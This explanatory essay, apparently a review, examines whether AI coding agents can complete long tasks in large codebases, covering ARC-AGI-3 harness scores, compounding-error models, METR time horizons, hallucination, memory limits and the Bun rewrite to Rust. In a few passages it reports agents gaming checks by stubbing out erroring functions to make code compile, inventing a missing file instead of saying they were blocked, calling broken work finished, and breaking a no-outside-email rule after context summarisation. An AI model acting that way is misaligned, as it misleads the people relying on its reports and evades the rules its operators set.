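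In the most recent comparison, by Davis and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4-Pro solved none of the 200 puzzles in each benchmark in April 2026. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 54% of a set of very hard Sudokus, all of the Snowflake Sudokus and 26% of a set of large mazes, with 50 puzzles in each test. The April scores poorly predicted what language models could do six months later, though Opus 5.5 still failed to solve 74% of the large mazes.

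A small transformer with 800,000 weights solved 99.999% of the hard Sudokus after training on 1,000 puzzles. It runs through its four layers 16 times before each decision and then searches. Accuracy fell to 48% when it ran through the layers only once. Comparing it with a general-purpose language model is not quite fair, because the language model handles a much wider range of tasks, but the result suggests that repeated computation and search can matter more than size on these puzzles.

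### ARC-AGI and unfamiliar rules

Tower of Hanoi is a well-known puzzle at any size, whereas the ARC-AGI benchmarks test how well people and machines adapt to tasks they have not seen before. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs them, reserves the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) for a system that could learn everything people can, as efficiently as they do. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, is the first interactive version. It consists of small turn-based games, all of which people can solve. The games have no instructions, so the player has to explore, work out the rules, guess the goal and plan how to reach it.

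Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose very quickly. The ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* reported that the best model at the benchmark's release, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. In July, the foundation's *Claude Opus 5* reported a score of 30.16% for Claude Opus 5. In September, its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

In the standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter instead uses features that OpenAI designed for its own model. It keeps Astra's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and compacts the history when it gets long. ARC Prize ran both at every setting for how much the model reasons:

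| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Sceptics can take the gap as evidence that much of Astra's score came from the software around the model. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard harness, and Astra failed to do so. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points more with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with maximum effort and no adapter. The article also corrects TNW's earlier comparison of Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score came from the standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% in that harness.

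Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that researchers also complained that rival developers could not use the adapter, although ARC Prize says its open-source testing repository documents both harnesses. The article also reports that a draft of OpenAI's announcement gave a score of 98.6%, which became 99.9% at launch. Both numbers are in ARC Prize's table, so OpenAI may simply have switched to the better setting. Choosing the best setting makes little difference here, since even the worst adapter score was 96.7%.

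The adapter's defenders have a good reply to the larger objection. Nothing in ARC Prize's description suggests that the adapter contains hints about the games. It lets the model keep its earlier reasoning, whereas the standard harness discards everything except the model's notes. A person who could remember only their notes between turns would probably do worse too. The network's weights were the same in both tests, so the 37-point gap can't come from a limit on what those weights can compute with the right context.

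The adapter score is more relevant for coding agents, because they already keep and compact their history. The standard score is better for comparing companies' models, at least until rival models have taken the same test with their own adapters. The gap between the two scores also shows how much a model's ability to adapt can depend on what it remembers.

With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra also needed fewer actions than the median person who finished the level on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had set this baseline by testing about 500 members of the public. Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, called the result "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark" in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer actions than models even once models could finish the games.

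Astra's scores on these games don't prove that it can adapt to every new problem. Some of the games are public, so developers could train on them and on imitations of them, and we can't tell from the scores how much of Astra's skill came from such practice. ARC Prize says that Astra is not AGI and notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals.

### From puzzles to an unfamiliar codebase

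ARC-AGI-3 is closer to software engineering than the Tower of Hanoi is, because an engineer who joins a project has to learn rules that nobody has written down in one place. In one extra test, ARC Prize let Astra write and run code while it played. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a program to find its way, then programs for fighting and for predicting patrols, and another that compared its predictions with what happened. People often learn an old system in much the same way, by guessing how it works and testing the guess.

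But this method can't uncover every rule in software. Suppose a billing program rounds one customer's invoices down because of a contract signed years ago. An agent can find the line that does the rounding and confirm what it does, but no experiment on the program will reveal whether the contract still applies, so the agent would have to ask someone. None of these puzzles tests whether a model notices that it needs to ask.

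Most private codebases are only partly unfamiliar to an agent, because they use common languages and libraries. But some companies have their own programming language or framework. The contrast between the Tower of Hanoi and River Crossing suggests that models may do much worse with these, even on simple tasks, just as Qwen's coding model did in the rare language D. Success on popular open-source projects could therefore overstate how useful an agent will be at such a company.

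Project size may be less of a problem than the theory of length generalisation implies, because software already contains some of the devices that Kraus and colleagues recommend. File paths and line numbers give places unique names, and version control records the old and new text of each change. An agent can also run the program to get a value instead of working it out. Nobody has shown that these features solve the problem in large projects, but they give an agent more help than a model gets when listing Tower of Hanoi moves.

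A better test would give agents the same kind of task in different codebases, varying size and familiarity separately. The agents should have their normal tools, and engineers new to the code should attempt the same tasks. If agents fell far behind the engineers only in the unfamiliar code, and more training on other unusual codebases didn't narrow the gap, that would be much stronger evidence of a ceiling than any of the puzzles provide.

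## Do small errors rule out long tasks?

In the Tower of Hanoi, even a small error rate per move makes most long solutions fail. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who helped develop deep learning, has argued in talks since 2023 that a similar build-up of errors dooms any model that generates text one token at a time. If each step succeeds with probability p, n steps all succeed with probability pⁿ. At 99.9% per step, the chance of success is about 37% over 1,000 steps and less than 0.01% over 10,000.

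The formula assumes that every step carries the same risk, that errors are independent and that nobody repairs a mistake. Coding agents break all three assumptions. Agents can complete long tasks by repairing their errors, but they overlook many mistakes, and one mistake can make the next more likely.

### What the formula leaves out

If an agent writes 5,000 tokens per job and gets 95% of its jobs right, LeCun's formula implies that it goes wrong only about once in 100,000 tokens. Such a low rate is plausible because many tokens in a program are nearly forced, like a closing bracket, and there are often several acceptable ways to continue. Most of the risk lies in a much smaller number of decisions, such as which function to change.

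Repairing mistakes makes a bigger difference. If an agent makes a mistake at one step in 1,000 but fixes 99% of its mistakes before they do any harm, only one step in 100,000 leaves a lasting error, and the agent gets through 1,000 steps 99% of the time. The formula still holds if p means the chance that a step leaves no lasting error. But p then depends on tests and tools as well as on the network, so the formula alone can't show that the architecture imposes a ceiling.

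Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same formula to argue, more optimistically, that small gains in accuracy per step can let an agent complete far longer tasks. An agent with 99% accuracy per step has an even chance of completing about 69 steps. At 99.9% accuracy, that rises to about 693 steps, and at 99.99% to about 6,900. These gains would look tiny on a benchmark of single steps, so progress could seem to stall there.

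They also tested how well models carry out a long task that needs no planning. The models received a dictionary that paired words with numbers. At each turn they had to look up some words and add the numbers to a running total. Accuracy per turn fell as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers rewrote the history so that a chosen share of the earlier answers was wrong, then measured accuracy at the same later turn. The more errors the history contained, the more new errors the models made.

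Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. Using a larger model did not fix it, but letting the model reason in writing before each answer largely did. Errors in a long run can therefore accumulate faster than independent errors would, because one mistake makes another more likely, but the fix does not require a new architecture.

### Do agents have a half-life?

METR times people on a set of mostly software tasks, runs agents on the same tasks and fits a curve relating each agent's success rate to the time people took. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed that the curve's shape could be explained by an agent having a constant chance of failing during each minute of human work. Its success rate would then halve each time the task grew by a fixed length, and its 50% time horizon would be its half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of completing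 a one-day task would have a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

If the half-life is h, the chance of completing a task of length t is 2^(−t/h). This equals 80% when t is 0.322h, so the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon. The 99% horizon is much shorter, at about h/70, so an agent with a half-life of eight hours could do only tasks of up to about seven minutes with 99% reliability.

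Ord's curve, which assumes a constant failure rate, fitted METR's early data about as well as METR's own curve did. It predicts that a model's 80% horizon will be about 0.32 times its 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. The curve fitted Claude Opus 4.5 much worse. METR estimated that model's 80% horizon at 27 minutes and its 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, a ratio of about 0.09. A constant failure rate would have put the 80% horizon at 93 minutes.

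Some of this misfit may be noise. METR's 95% confidence interval for the longer horizon ran from under two hours to over 20 hours because its suite had too few long tasks. In January, METR (2026) released a larger suite with 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14. The results also depend on modelling choices, and METR (2026) reported in March that they were becoming more sensitive to these choices as the suite saturated. Fixing one modelling mistake had cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

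Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a curve that lets the failure rate change during a task. The curve's shape parameter is 1 if the rate is constant and less than 1 if it falls. The parameter was below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for people. On a simple reading, the failure rate falls as an agent gets further into a task, and it falls faster for people, perhaps because they are better at correcting mistakes. In February 2026, Ord accepted the result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and gave up the assumption of a constant rate.

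That reading may be wrong, because tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent fails at a constant rate throughout each task, but its half-life is 18 hours on 60% of tasks and 30 minutes on the rest. With success rates averaged over all tasks, its 50% horizon would be about 4 hours 46 minutes and its 80% horizon about 28 minutes, almost exactly Opus 4.5's results. The hard tasks lower the average success rate even at short lengths. At long lengths, nearly all the successes come from the easy tasks, so the failure rate seems to fall even though it stays constant within each task.

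Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to his original paper. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves a general version. If a METR-style curve puts the 80% horizon below a quarter of the 50% horizon, the same curve could arise whether the failure rate within each task is falling, constant or rising.

Zhao tried to tell these cases apart by looking at repeated runs. If an agent fails at a constant rate, it is as likely to succeed twice at a one-hour task as once at an equally demanding two-hour task. If the rate rises during a task, success at the two-hour task is less likely. In METR's older data, the five strongest models seemed to have rising failure rates. In the newer data, this result disappeared for all ten of the strongest models when Zhao used only tasks whose human times were measured rather than estimated.

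The method also assumes that hard tasks are equally common at every length. Even a genuine result could arise because longer tasks are harder for agents than the time humans take would suggest, rather than because agents perform worse as a task goes on. Zhao proposes testing agents on the same task cut to several lengths.

Nobody yet knows how long a task agents can complete with 99% reliability. Hamilton's and METR's curves both fit the data about equally well, but according to Ord, Hamilton's gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as METR's. That difference would matter a lot to a company deciding whether to let an agent work unsupervised.

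### Are long tasks harder than their parts?

In *Benchmarking the Residual*, Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) propose comparing an agent's success rate on a whole task with the rate predicted from its success on the parts. If an agent completes each of four repairs 80% of the time, it should complete all four about 41% of the time, since 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41. If it completes all four only 10% of the time, the length of the task has added difficulty. The horizon residual measures this as the natural logarithm of predicted success divided by actual success, which is about 1.4 here. A residual near zero means ordinary compounding explains the result. A negative residual means the agent did better than predicted, perhaps by fixing earlier mistakes.

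Their paper proposes the measure without testing it at scale, but it describes several experiments that come close to doing so. One uses ChainSWE, a set of 304 bugs from 54 projects, arranged in chains. Agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when the earlier ones had been fixed correctly for them, but only 36.5% when they had to build on their own earlier changes. The state of the code must have made later work harder. Compounding can't explain the drop, because each bug is scored separately and the bugs are the same in both cases.

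That still leaves open whether agents write code that is hard to build on or simply leave mistakes in it. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, tried to separate the two. Their benchmark has 280 chains of 20 requests, taken from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. An agent handles each request in a fresh conversation, starting from whatever code it left last time. Hidden tests check the code after every request, but the agent never learns the result. Ten agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, had these average results:

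| What the agent had to do | Average success |
|---|---|
| Complete one request from correct code | 95% |
| Complete 20 requests with no failure at any point | 39% |
| Have everything working after request 20 | 51% |
| Have everything working after request 20 in at least one of eight attempts | 71% |

LeCun's formula predicts the second row well, since 0.95²⁰ is about 36%. Its prediction for the third row is too low because agents sometimes fix an earlier failure while working on something else. By this rough calculation, the horizon residual is slightly negative, although Peng and colleagues would want a prediction for each chain before averaging.

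The formula does not describe what happens after the first failure. When the earlier code was correct, agents did nearly as well on their own code as on human code, with a gap of at most about four percentage points for any model. When the previous request had failed unnoticed, they failed the next one 9 to 19 percentage points more often than when they started it from the developers' code. Later work fixed only 14% to 33% of the failed tests. Because each conversation started afresh, the extra failures came from the faulty code and not from a confusing transcript.

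Scoring a long task only as a pass or failure also hides how much of it an agent finished. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave partial credit on 46 long tasks, such as reproducing a scientific result or repairing a data pipeline. The best of 17 models, Grok 4.5, earned at least 95% of the credit on only 28.3% of the tasks. Across all models, runs that earned between 75% and 95% were almost twice as common as runs that earned at least 95%. Runs averaged 88.9 minutes and had to stop at 90, so these scores may partly reflect the time limit rather than a limit on the models' ability.

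### Can votes and tests remove the errors?

If three independent attempts at a question each have a 10% chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong only if at least two attempts are wrong. The probability of that is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8%. Engineers have long used this kind of redundancy to build reliable systems from unreliable parts.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) applied voting to the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. The system used separate model calls for each move, giving them the current position and the solution method. It kept sampling answers for a move until one led the vote by a set margin. It also discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted, since these are signs of faulty reasoning that may lead several calls to the same mistake. The system solved the puzzle without an error.

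Increasing the margin by one vote can greatly improve the chance of solving the whole puzzle. Suppose each vote is right 99% of the time, votes are independent and all the wrong votes agree. With a margin of three, the wrong answer wins about once in a million moves, so the chance of solving the whole puzzle is 34%. With a margin of four, the wrong answer wins about once in 100 million moves, and the chance rises to 99%.

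This is strong evidence against the claim that compounding errors rule out long tasks in general. It is weaker evidence about software engineering. A known method splits the puzzle into tiny steps, and the system can count votes because correct answers are identical. Counting votes could be harder in software, where two correct patches for the same bug may have almost no lines in common. Someone also has to divide a software project into parts, and a mistake in the division would affect every vote on the parts.

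Voting also depends on the attempts making different mistakes. Suppose every attempt gets the same 5% of questions wrong, and independent errors on the rest bring each attempt's total error rate to 10%. A majority of three is then wrong 5.8% of the time, about twice as often as if all errors were independent. Adding more votes can't bring the error rate below 5%.

Coding agents seem to share many of their errors. In Cuadron and Gupta's experiment, none of the ten models completed 16% of the chains on the first attempt, while all ten completed another 16%. Cuadron and Gupta would have expected fewer than one such chain out of 280 if the models had failed independently. Repeated attempts by the same model also tended to have the same result. If every attempt at every chain had a 51% chance of success, at least one of eight would succeed more than 99% of the time, but the actual figure was 71%.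 Even 71% overstates the practical benefit of extra attempts, because the user still has to recognise the successful one.

METR's data show a similar pattern. Zhao cites an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian, who found that repeated runs of the same agent on the same task all had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent. Much of this consistency comes from agents repeatedly failing the same tasks. Requiring an agent to succeed every time still shortens the tasks it can handle. Another analysis that Zhao cites, by Merlet Echavarría, found that requiring four successes out of four reduces the average 50% horizon by a factor of about 2.3 to 2.4.

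Tests can catch shared errors that votes miss, but only if they cover the mistake. Suppose an agent gets a request wrong 10% of the time, its tests catch 80% of the wrong versions, and it tries again until the tests pass. About 2.2% of the accepted work is still wrong, which leaves a 64% chance that 20 requests in a row are correct. More retries don't help, because the remaining mistakes already pass the tests.

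### Work that agents wrongly call finished

The agents in Cuadron and Gupta's study wrote and ran their own tests, but these barely reduced the chance of a hidden failure. One likely reason is that an agent that misunderstands a request will test for the wrong behaviour. Depending on the model, the agents' work failed the hidden tests for 16% to 34% of the requests in the chains, although agents were supposed to submit work only once they believed it met the specification. Often the agent had broken something the request did not mention.

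Having another model review the work did not solve the problem. Cuadron and Gupta took pairs of correct and incorrect implementations, showed each implementation separately to ten models, and asked whether it was right. The models answered correctly 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The Claude, GLM and Kimi models accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong implementations. The GPT models were stricter but rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones.

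A little outside information helped more. After each failed request, the researchers told the agent only that verification had failed and gave it one chance to repair its work. This raised average chain completion from 51% to 59%. Once an agent had fixed a mistake, the next request was no more likely to fail than if the code had always been correct. For two models, one message naming the failing tests helped as much as about three of the bare messages. But the repairs also raised, by 3 to 9 percentage points, the share of chains in which a working test broke at some stage.

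The message did not need to be perfectly reliable, since wrongly rejecting one correct submission in ten lowered chain completion by at most two points. That is encouraging for users who can tell that a program doesn't work properly but can't say why. The average agent with this help still failed about four chains in ten.

Flaws in the benchmark may have caused some of the failures. A language model wrote the specifications from the hidden tests, and no person has reviewed them. Three models checked each specification, but a vague one could still make every agent fail the same request, which would look like a shared error. Many of the projects are also small, and in a series of 20 requests, each request does not necessarily depend on the one before it.

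### Is hallucination inevitable?

A hallucination is a plausible but false claim stated as fact in a model's output, such as a call to a library function that does not exist. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination Is Inevitable*, proved that every language model must hallucinate on some questions. Their proof lists all possible models and all possible questions. It defines the correct answer to the first question as something the first model doesn't output, the correct answer to the second as something neither of the first two models outputs, and so on, so every model on the list is wrong about infinitely many questions.

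The proof applies to every computer program that must always answer, so it doesn't show a weakness specific to transformers. It also defines the correct answers to make the models wrong, so it can't show how often a model will be wrong about real questions.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and Zhang (2025) attribute some errors to facts, such as people's birthdays, that follow no pattern a model could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, they expect a model that has only learned to predict text to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Function names in a company's private code are similar, because a model that has never seen them can only guess or look them up.

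But they don't think hallucination is inevitable, because a model can answer "I don't know". They blame its persistence partly on grading. If a correct answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, guessing is always the better strategy. They found this kind of scoring in most of the popular benchmarks they examined, including SWE-bench, which tests whether agents can fix real bugs. They propose stating a confidence threshold and setting the penalty for wrong answers to match. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer would lose three points, so guessing would raise a model's expected score only if its confidence was above 75%.

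Abstaining can greatly reduce the number of wrong answers a model gives. When OpenAI announced the paper, it compared two of its small models on a set of factual questions. One almost never abstained, and got 24% of the questions right and 75% wrong. The other abstained on 52%, and got 22% right and 26% wrong. A leaderboard that counted only correct answers would rank the first model higher.

For coding agents, a verifier can catch many wrong guesses. If an agent invents a function, the program crashes when it reaches that line, and the agent can look up the right name. Abstention matters more when the program runs but rests on a guess. Suppose an agent doesn't know whether a database stores times in local time or in UTC. It picks one and writes tests that assume the same thing, so every test passes even if it guessed wrong. A scoring rule that rewarded asking would help only if the agent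 could tell that it was guessing, and the review experiment suggests that models are poor at judging finished code. Cuadron and Gupta's agents had nobody to ask, so their results don't show how many failures asking the user would have prevented.

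## Can an agent with limited memory work on a large codebase?

An engineer who has worked on a system for five years probably remembers whether its database stores local time or UTC. A coding agent starts each session with no memory of a private codebase, because its weights don't change with use, and it can take in only as much code as fits in its context window. Some programmers see this as the main obstacle to automating their work, because they have never written down much of what they know, such as which module breaks whenever someone refactors it.

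The evidence so far suggests that limited memory makes work on large codebases more expensive and error-prone, but not impossible. An agent usually needs only the facts that its next edit depends on, not the whole codebase at once, but it often has to identify those facts itself.

### Five million tokens in a window of one million

Bun, a program that runs and packages JavaScript, had 535,496 lines of code in early 2026, or about 5.4 million tokens at an assumed ten tokens per line. A context window of one million tokens would hold less than a fifth of it, even if the code left no room for instructions, test results or the model's own output. Old code reviews, design documents and staff messages would add far more.

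A larger context window would not solve every problem that people describe as a lack of memory. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, distinguishes between how much text a model can take in at once, how many steps a task needs, and whether a system keeps information between sessions. A harness can get through a long task with a short window by summarising as it goes. If nothing saves what the model learned, it starts each session from scratch, even with a very large window.

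Long windows also require a lot of computation and memory. In standard attention, the model compares each token with every earlier one, so a text of one million tokens requires about 500 billion comparisons each time the operation runs. Five million tokens require 25 times as many. Providers can avoid most of the repeated work by storing intermediate results for text that hasn't changed, but the stored results take up memory on the chips, and the model still compares each new token with everything before it. Some designs reduce the computation by comparing each token with only a selection of earlier ones, but they may leave out a relevant token.

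Models may also make worse use of a long text than a short one. A study by Liu and colleagues found that models used facts in the middle of a long input less reliably than facts near either end. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) looked for a similar effect on instructions by giving agents eight formatting rules during a debugging session, three about what to include and five about what to avoid. In three of the four models with detailed results, the agents increasingly broke the prohibitions as the conversation grew but kept following the requirements. The fourth, Gemma 4 31B, almost never broke a rule. A developer who only checked that each reply still began with the required prefix would not notice the broken prohibitions.

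### Missing facts and distant facts

An edit can be wrong because of something in a different file. If an agent renames a function, it has to update every file that calls it, and if it adds a setting, the setting has to match what the program expects. *The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents fail at such edits because the facts they need from other files are too far back in the context or missing from it.

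The researchers generated projects with eight groups of three files. Each group depended on a random value stored in one file, and four of the project's 32 tests depended on each value. When they removed some of the values, agents typically failed exactly four more tests for each one. The design almost guarantees this, because nobody can guess a random value and the groups are independent.

When the value was supplied and only its distance from the edit changed, success stayed the same at distances of up to 128,000 characters for a coding agent and 200,000 for a model without tools. In another test, the agent was given 16 rules once, followed by up to 96 unrelated tasks, one at a time. It followed every rule to the end without rereading them, by which point its context had grown to about 140,000 tokens.

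These distances are short compared with the largest context windows. At about four characters per token, 200,000 characters is 50,000 tokens, or a twentieth of a one-million-token window. So the experiments suggest that distance matters little over a modest coding session, but they don't show what happens when a window is nearly full.

A model also doesn't need to read a fact it already knows from training. Mohammadi and colleagues asked models to update code for four invented libraries without letting them see any files. In 154 attempts, no model met any of the 12 requirements. With the rules and source code in the prompt, 299 of 300 attempts met at least nine. The models did much better with Pydantic, a popular Python library. Without seeing any files, they passed the same 53 of 79 tests in 32 of 36 attempts. When the researchers renamed everything in the library, the usual score fell to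 24. This supports the earlier worry that success on popular open-source projects overstates how useful an agent will be on a company's private code.

Agents also differ in what they do when they lack a fact. With every required value missing, some said they were blocked, while others made something up:

| Model and harness | Runs in which the agent said it was blocked |
|---|---|
| Opus, Claude Code | 8 of 8 |
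| Fable, Claude Code | 6 of 8 |
| Sonnet, Claude Code | 2 of 8 |
| Haiku, Claude Code | 1 of 8 |
| GPT-5, Codex CLI | 0 of 8 |
| GLM-5.2, opencode | 0 of 6 |

Haiku wrote its own version of the missing file in three of its eight runs, while Opus always recognised that it would have to guess. That is encouraging for rewarding agents for asking questions, although a missing file is much easier to notice than an unstated assumption about time zones.

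The theory has not yet worked on real projects. For each edit, Mohammadi and colleagues measured how many of the linked files the agent had recently read. On SWE-bench, this measure predicted success no better than chance. This may be because the models had learned those projects during training, or because import statements, which the researchers used to link files, are a poor guide to what a fix depends on.

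### Finding the right code and still failing

Agents often find the code they need to change and then change it wrongly. *Coherence Collapse* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16,758 agent runs with the project developers' fixes. On two of the three harnesses, 60% to 69% of the stronger models' failures on SWE-bench came after the agent had edited at least half of the right functions.

The researchers then classified 914 failures of this kind and attributed about 40% of them to what they call coherence collapse, in which an agent abandons or overwrites its own progress. In 266 cases, the agent edited the right file at least three times, but none of those edits survived into its final patch. In another 97, the agent made an edit that resembled the correct fix, then damaged it with a later one. Five of those edits were identical to the developers' fix, and all five passed the full test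 suite when the researchers restored them.

Apart from those five, only 25 of the damaged edits came close to the developers' fix, and the others may never have worked. These results therefore don't show that agents regularly throw away correct solutions. An agent may keep rewriting the same file because it hasn't identified the cause of the bug.

The role of memory is also unclear. Repeated rewriting was more common in longer runs, which could mean that the agents lost track of what they were doing or that hard bugs take longer. Damage to a nearly correct fix was equally common in short and long runs, so a crowded context window probably isn't the main cause. A harness could prevent some of this damage with little overhead by saving each version that passes more tests and going back to the best one. The study used models no newer than GPT-5, so current agents may have these problems less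 often.

Large codebases also come with rules about how to write new code. Dente, Satriani and Papotti (2026), in *Constraint decay*, asked agents to build the server side of a web application with the same 19 operations under increasingly strict rules. The loosest version specified only the web framework, and stricter versions added a layered architecture, a particular database and a particular library for accessing it. The behavioural tests stayed the same. Among the eight stronger combinations of model and harness, the share of checks passed fell by an average of 30 percentage points between the loosest and strictest versions. For GPT-5.2, the most capable model they tested, it fell from 78% to 48%.

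Despite the name "constraint decay", the agents usually obeyed the rules but wrote programs that didn't work properly. When Dente and colleagues ignored rule violations and counted only the behaviour tests, the average drop was still 28 points.

Specifying a database lowered performance the most, by 14 or 19 points depending on the database, while specifying the layered architecture lowered it by nine. Some of the decline probably reflects a harder task, because an agent that is free to choose could store its data in a simpler form. The specification also fitted within the models' context windows, so the results are not good evidence of a memory limit. They still matter for the wider question of general software-engineering ability, because engineers at large companies seldom get to choose the database.

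### How agents get around the window

Developers mainly use four workarounds: search, notes, summaries and sub-agents.

With search, the agent never loads the whole codebase. Suppose it has to change how a shop calculates a discount. It searches for the word "discount", opens the files that mention it, looks up the functions they call, makes the change and runs the tests. If any tests fail, it uses the errors to find more files to read. Twenty files of 400 lines would take about 80,000 tokens, which fits easily in a context window of one million tokens.

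Search works less well when the agent doesn't know what to look for. A design document's rule that promotions must never reduce a price below cost might not contain the word "discount", so a search for that word could miss it. Searching can also be wasteful. Mohammadi and colleagues compared six combinations of model and harness on tasks that all six completed. The most text each held in its context window at once differed by a factor of only 1.8, but the total each processed differed by a factor of 12.8, because some repeatedly sent the same material to the model.

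To carry information from one session to the next, the agent or a person can record the project's conventions and past decisions in a file, which the harness adds to the prompt in later sessions. These notes can become outdated. In Mohammadi and colleagues' experiments, when a written standard contradicted the working code, the agents followed the standard in all 39 runs, even when it required worse code. They chose the better form every time with a correct standard, 33% of the time with no standard, by following the existing code, and never with an outdated standard. A team that won't maintain its notes would therefore be better off deleting them.

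Some written rules can become automatic checks, which an agent can't overlook. *ContextCov* (2026) creates such checks from the instruction files that developers write for agents. For example, the code editor VS Code has rules about which layers of the program may depend on which. ContextCov maps the dependencies in the code and reports any that break these rules. For rules that depend on the purpose of the code, it uses a language model to judge compliance. This is probably less reliable, given how poorly models reviewed code in Cuadron and Gupta's experiment.

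When a session outgrows the context window, the harness can summarise the history, as Codex does in compaction. The agent then loses whatever the summary left out, unless it can find that information again. *Governance Decay* (2026) gave agents a company rule, such as not sending email to outside addresses, followed by enough harmless work to trigger a summary. It then asked for something that would break the rule. Across seven models, summarising the history raised violations of the email rule by 62 percentage points. Summarising had little effect on compliance with general safety norms, which the models follow even when nobody states them. A harness could avoid much of this problem by carrying the rules over word for word instead of summarising them.

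Sub-agents provide more context windows. The main agent divides the work and gives each sub-agent a short description of its part. Each sub-agent reads the files it needs in its own window and returns only its result, so the main agent doesn't have to hold all the details. This works best when the parts are independent. In a small experiment, Mohammadi and colleagues gave Codex a migration whose files depended heavily on one another. It succeeded in two of six runs with sub-agents and in all three runs without them. On 12 unrelated fixes, Codex and Claude both succeeded every time with or without sub-agents, and Claude finished 30% faster with them. These samples are too small to be conclusive, but the pattern makes sense because two agents can easily make incompatible decisions if neither can see what the other has read.

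### Does an agent need to learn on the job?

None of the four workarounds changes the model's weights. Continual learning would update them from experience, so an agent could get to know a system as an engineer does. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel calls the lack of continual learning a huge bottleneck, and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy gives it as one reason he thinks truly capable agents are about a decade away. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested that continual learning may be unnecessary because models can learn so much from a long context.

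An agent with limited memory can be compared to an experienced programmer who forgets everything about their company each night but can keep a million words of notes. Optimists think this programmer could still make good progress on a large project. Sceptics doubt it, because the notes would pile up and the programmer wouldn't know which ones mattered that day. Agents can already reorganise their notes, though not very well, so part of the dispute is over how quickly they will get better at this.

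Optimists also point out that companies survive losing most of a team. Like an agent, the replacements missed the old meetings and don't know the unwritten decisions, yet they eventually become productive. This is a good reply to the claim that an agent can't work on a system without years of background, but a weaker one to the claim that the replacements succeed because they keep learning for months.

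The simplest form of continual learning would be to fine-tune a model on a company's code, documents and past discussions. But training on new material can damage older skills, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. The company would also have to repeat the fine-tuning whenever it switched to a better model, and better models currently arrive every few months.

Knowledge in a model's weights can also become outdated, and nobody can delete it like a line in a file. Mohammadi and colleagues renamed some functions and other identifiers in a library the models had learned in training, and gave them the new names. The models mixed the old and new versions of a name in 8% of cases when five names had changed, and in over a third when ten or more had. A model that had learned last year's version of a company's code might make similar mistakes.

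In test-time training, a more ambitious approach, a model updates some of its weights while it reads. A version published at the end of 2025 let small models predict long texts about as well as ordinary transformers, but these models were much worse at recalling specific details. That is a serious drawback in programming, where a function name has to be exactly right. For now, it may be best to store general habits in the weights and exact facts in files the agent can search.

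### Rewriting Bun in 11 days

In May 2026, AI agents translated all of Bun from the programming language Zig to Rust. Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, was tired of fixing memory errors that Rust's compiler would catch. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes running about 64 copies of Claude at a time for 11 days, which cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. He is not neutral, because he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, but others can inspect much of the result.

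The project shows how agents can work on a codebase several times larger than their context window. Sumner first spent about three hours with Claude working out how to express common Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide. Other agents went through the code and recorded how long each piece of data had to stay in memory. Sumner tried the process on three of the 1,448 files before running it on the rest. An average file had about 370 lines, or roughly 3,700 tokens, so an agent had plenty of room for one file, its translation and the instructions. Two other agents looked for mistakes in each translation, seeing only the changes and not the reasoning behind them.

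The agents made up for their limited memory by rereading a lot. They processed nearly 78 billion tokens of input, enough to read the original code about 14,500 times. More than 90% of those tokens came from stored results, which are much cheaper than fresh input.

Sumner still had to supervise closely. Within the first two minutes of the full run, agents were interfering with one another's work through Git, which tracks changes to the code. When he asked them to make everything compile, some replaced the functions that had errors with empty placeholders. He usually dealt with such problems by changing the agents' instructions rather than correcting the code himself.

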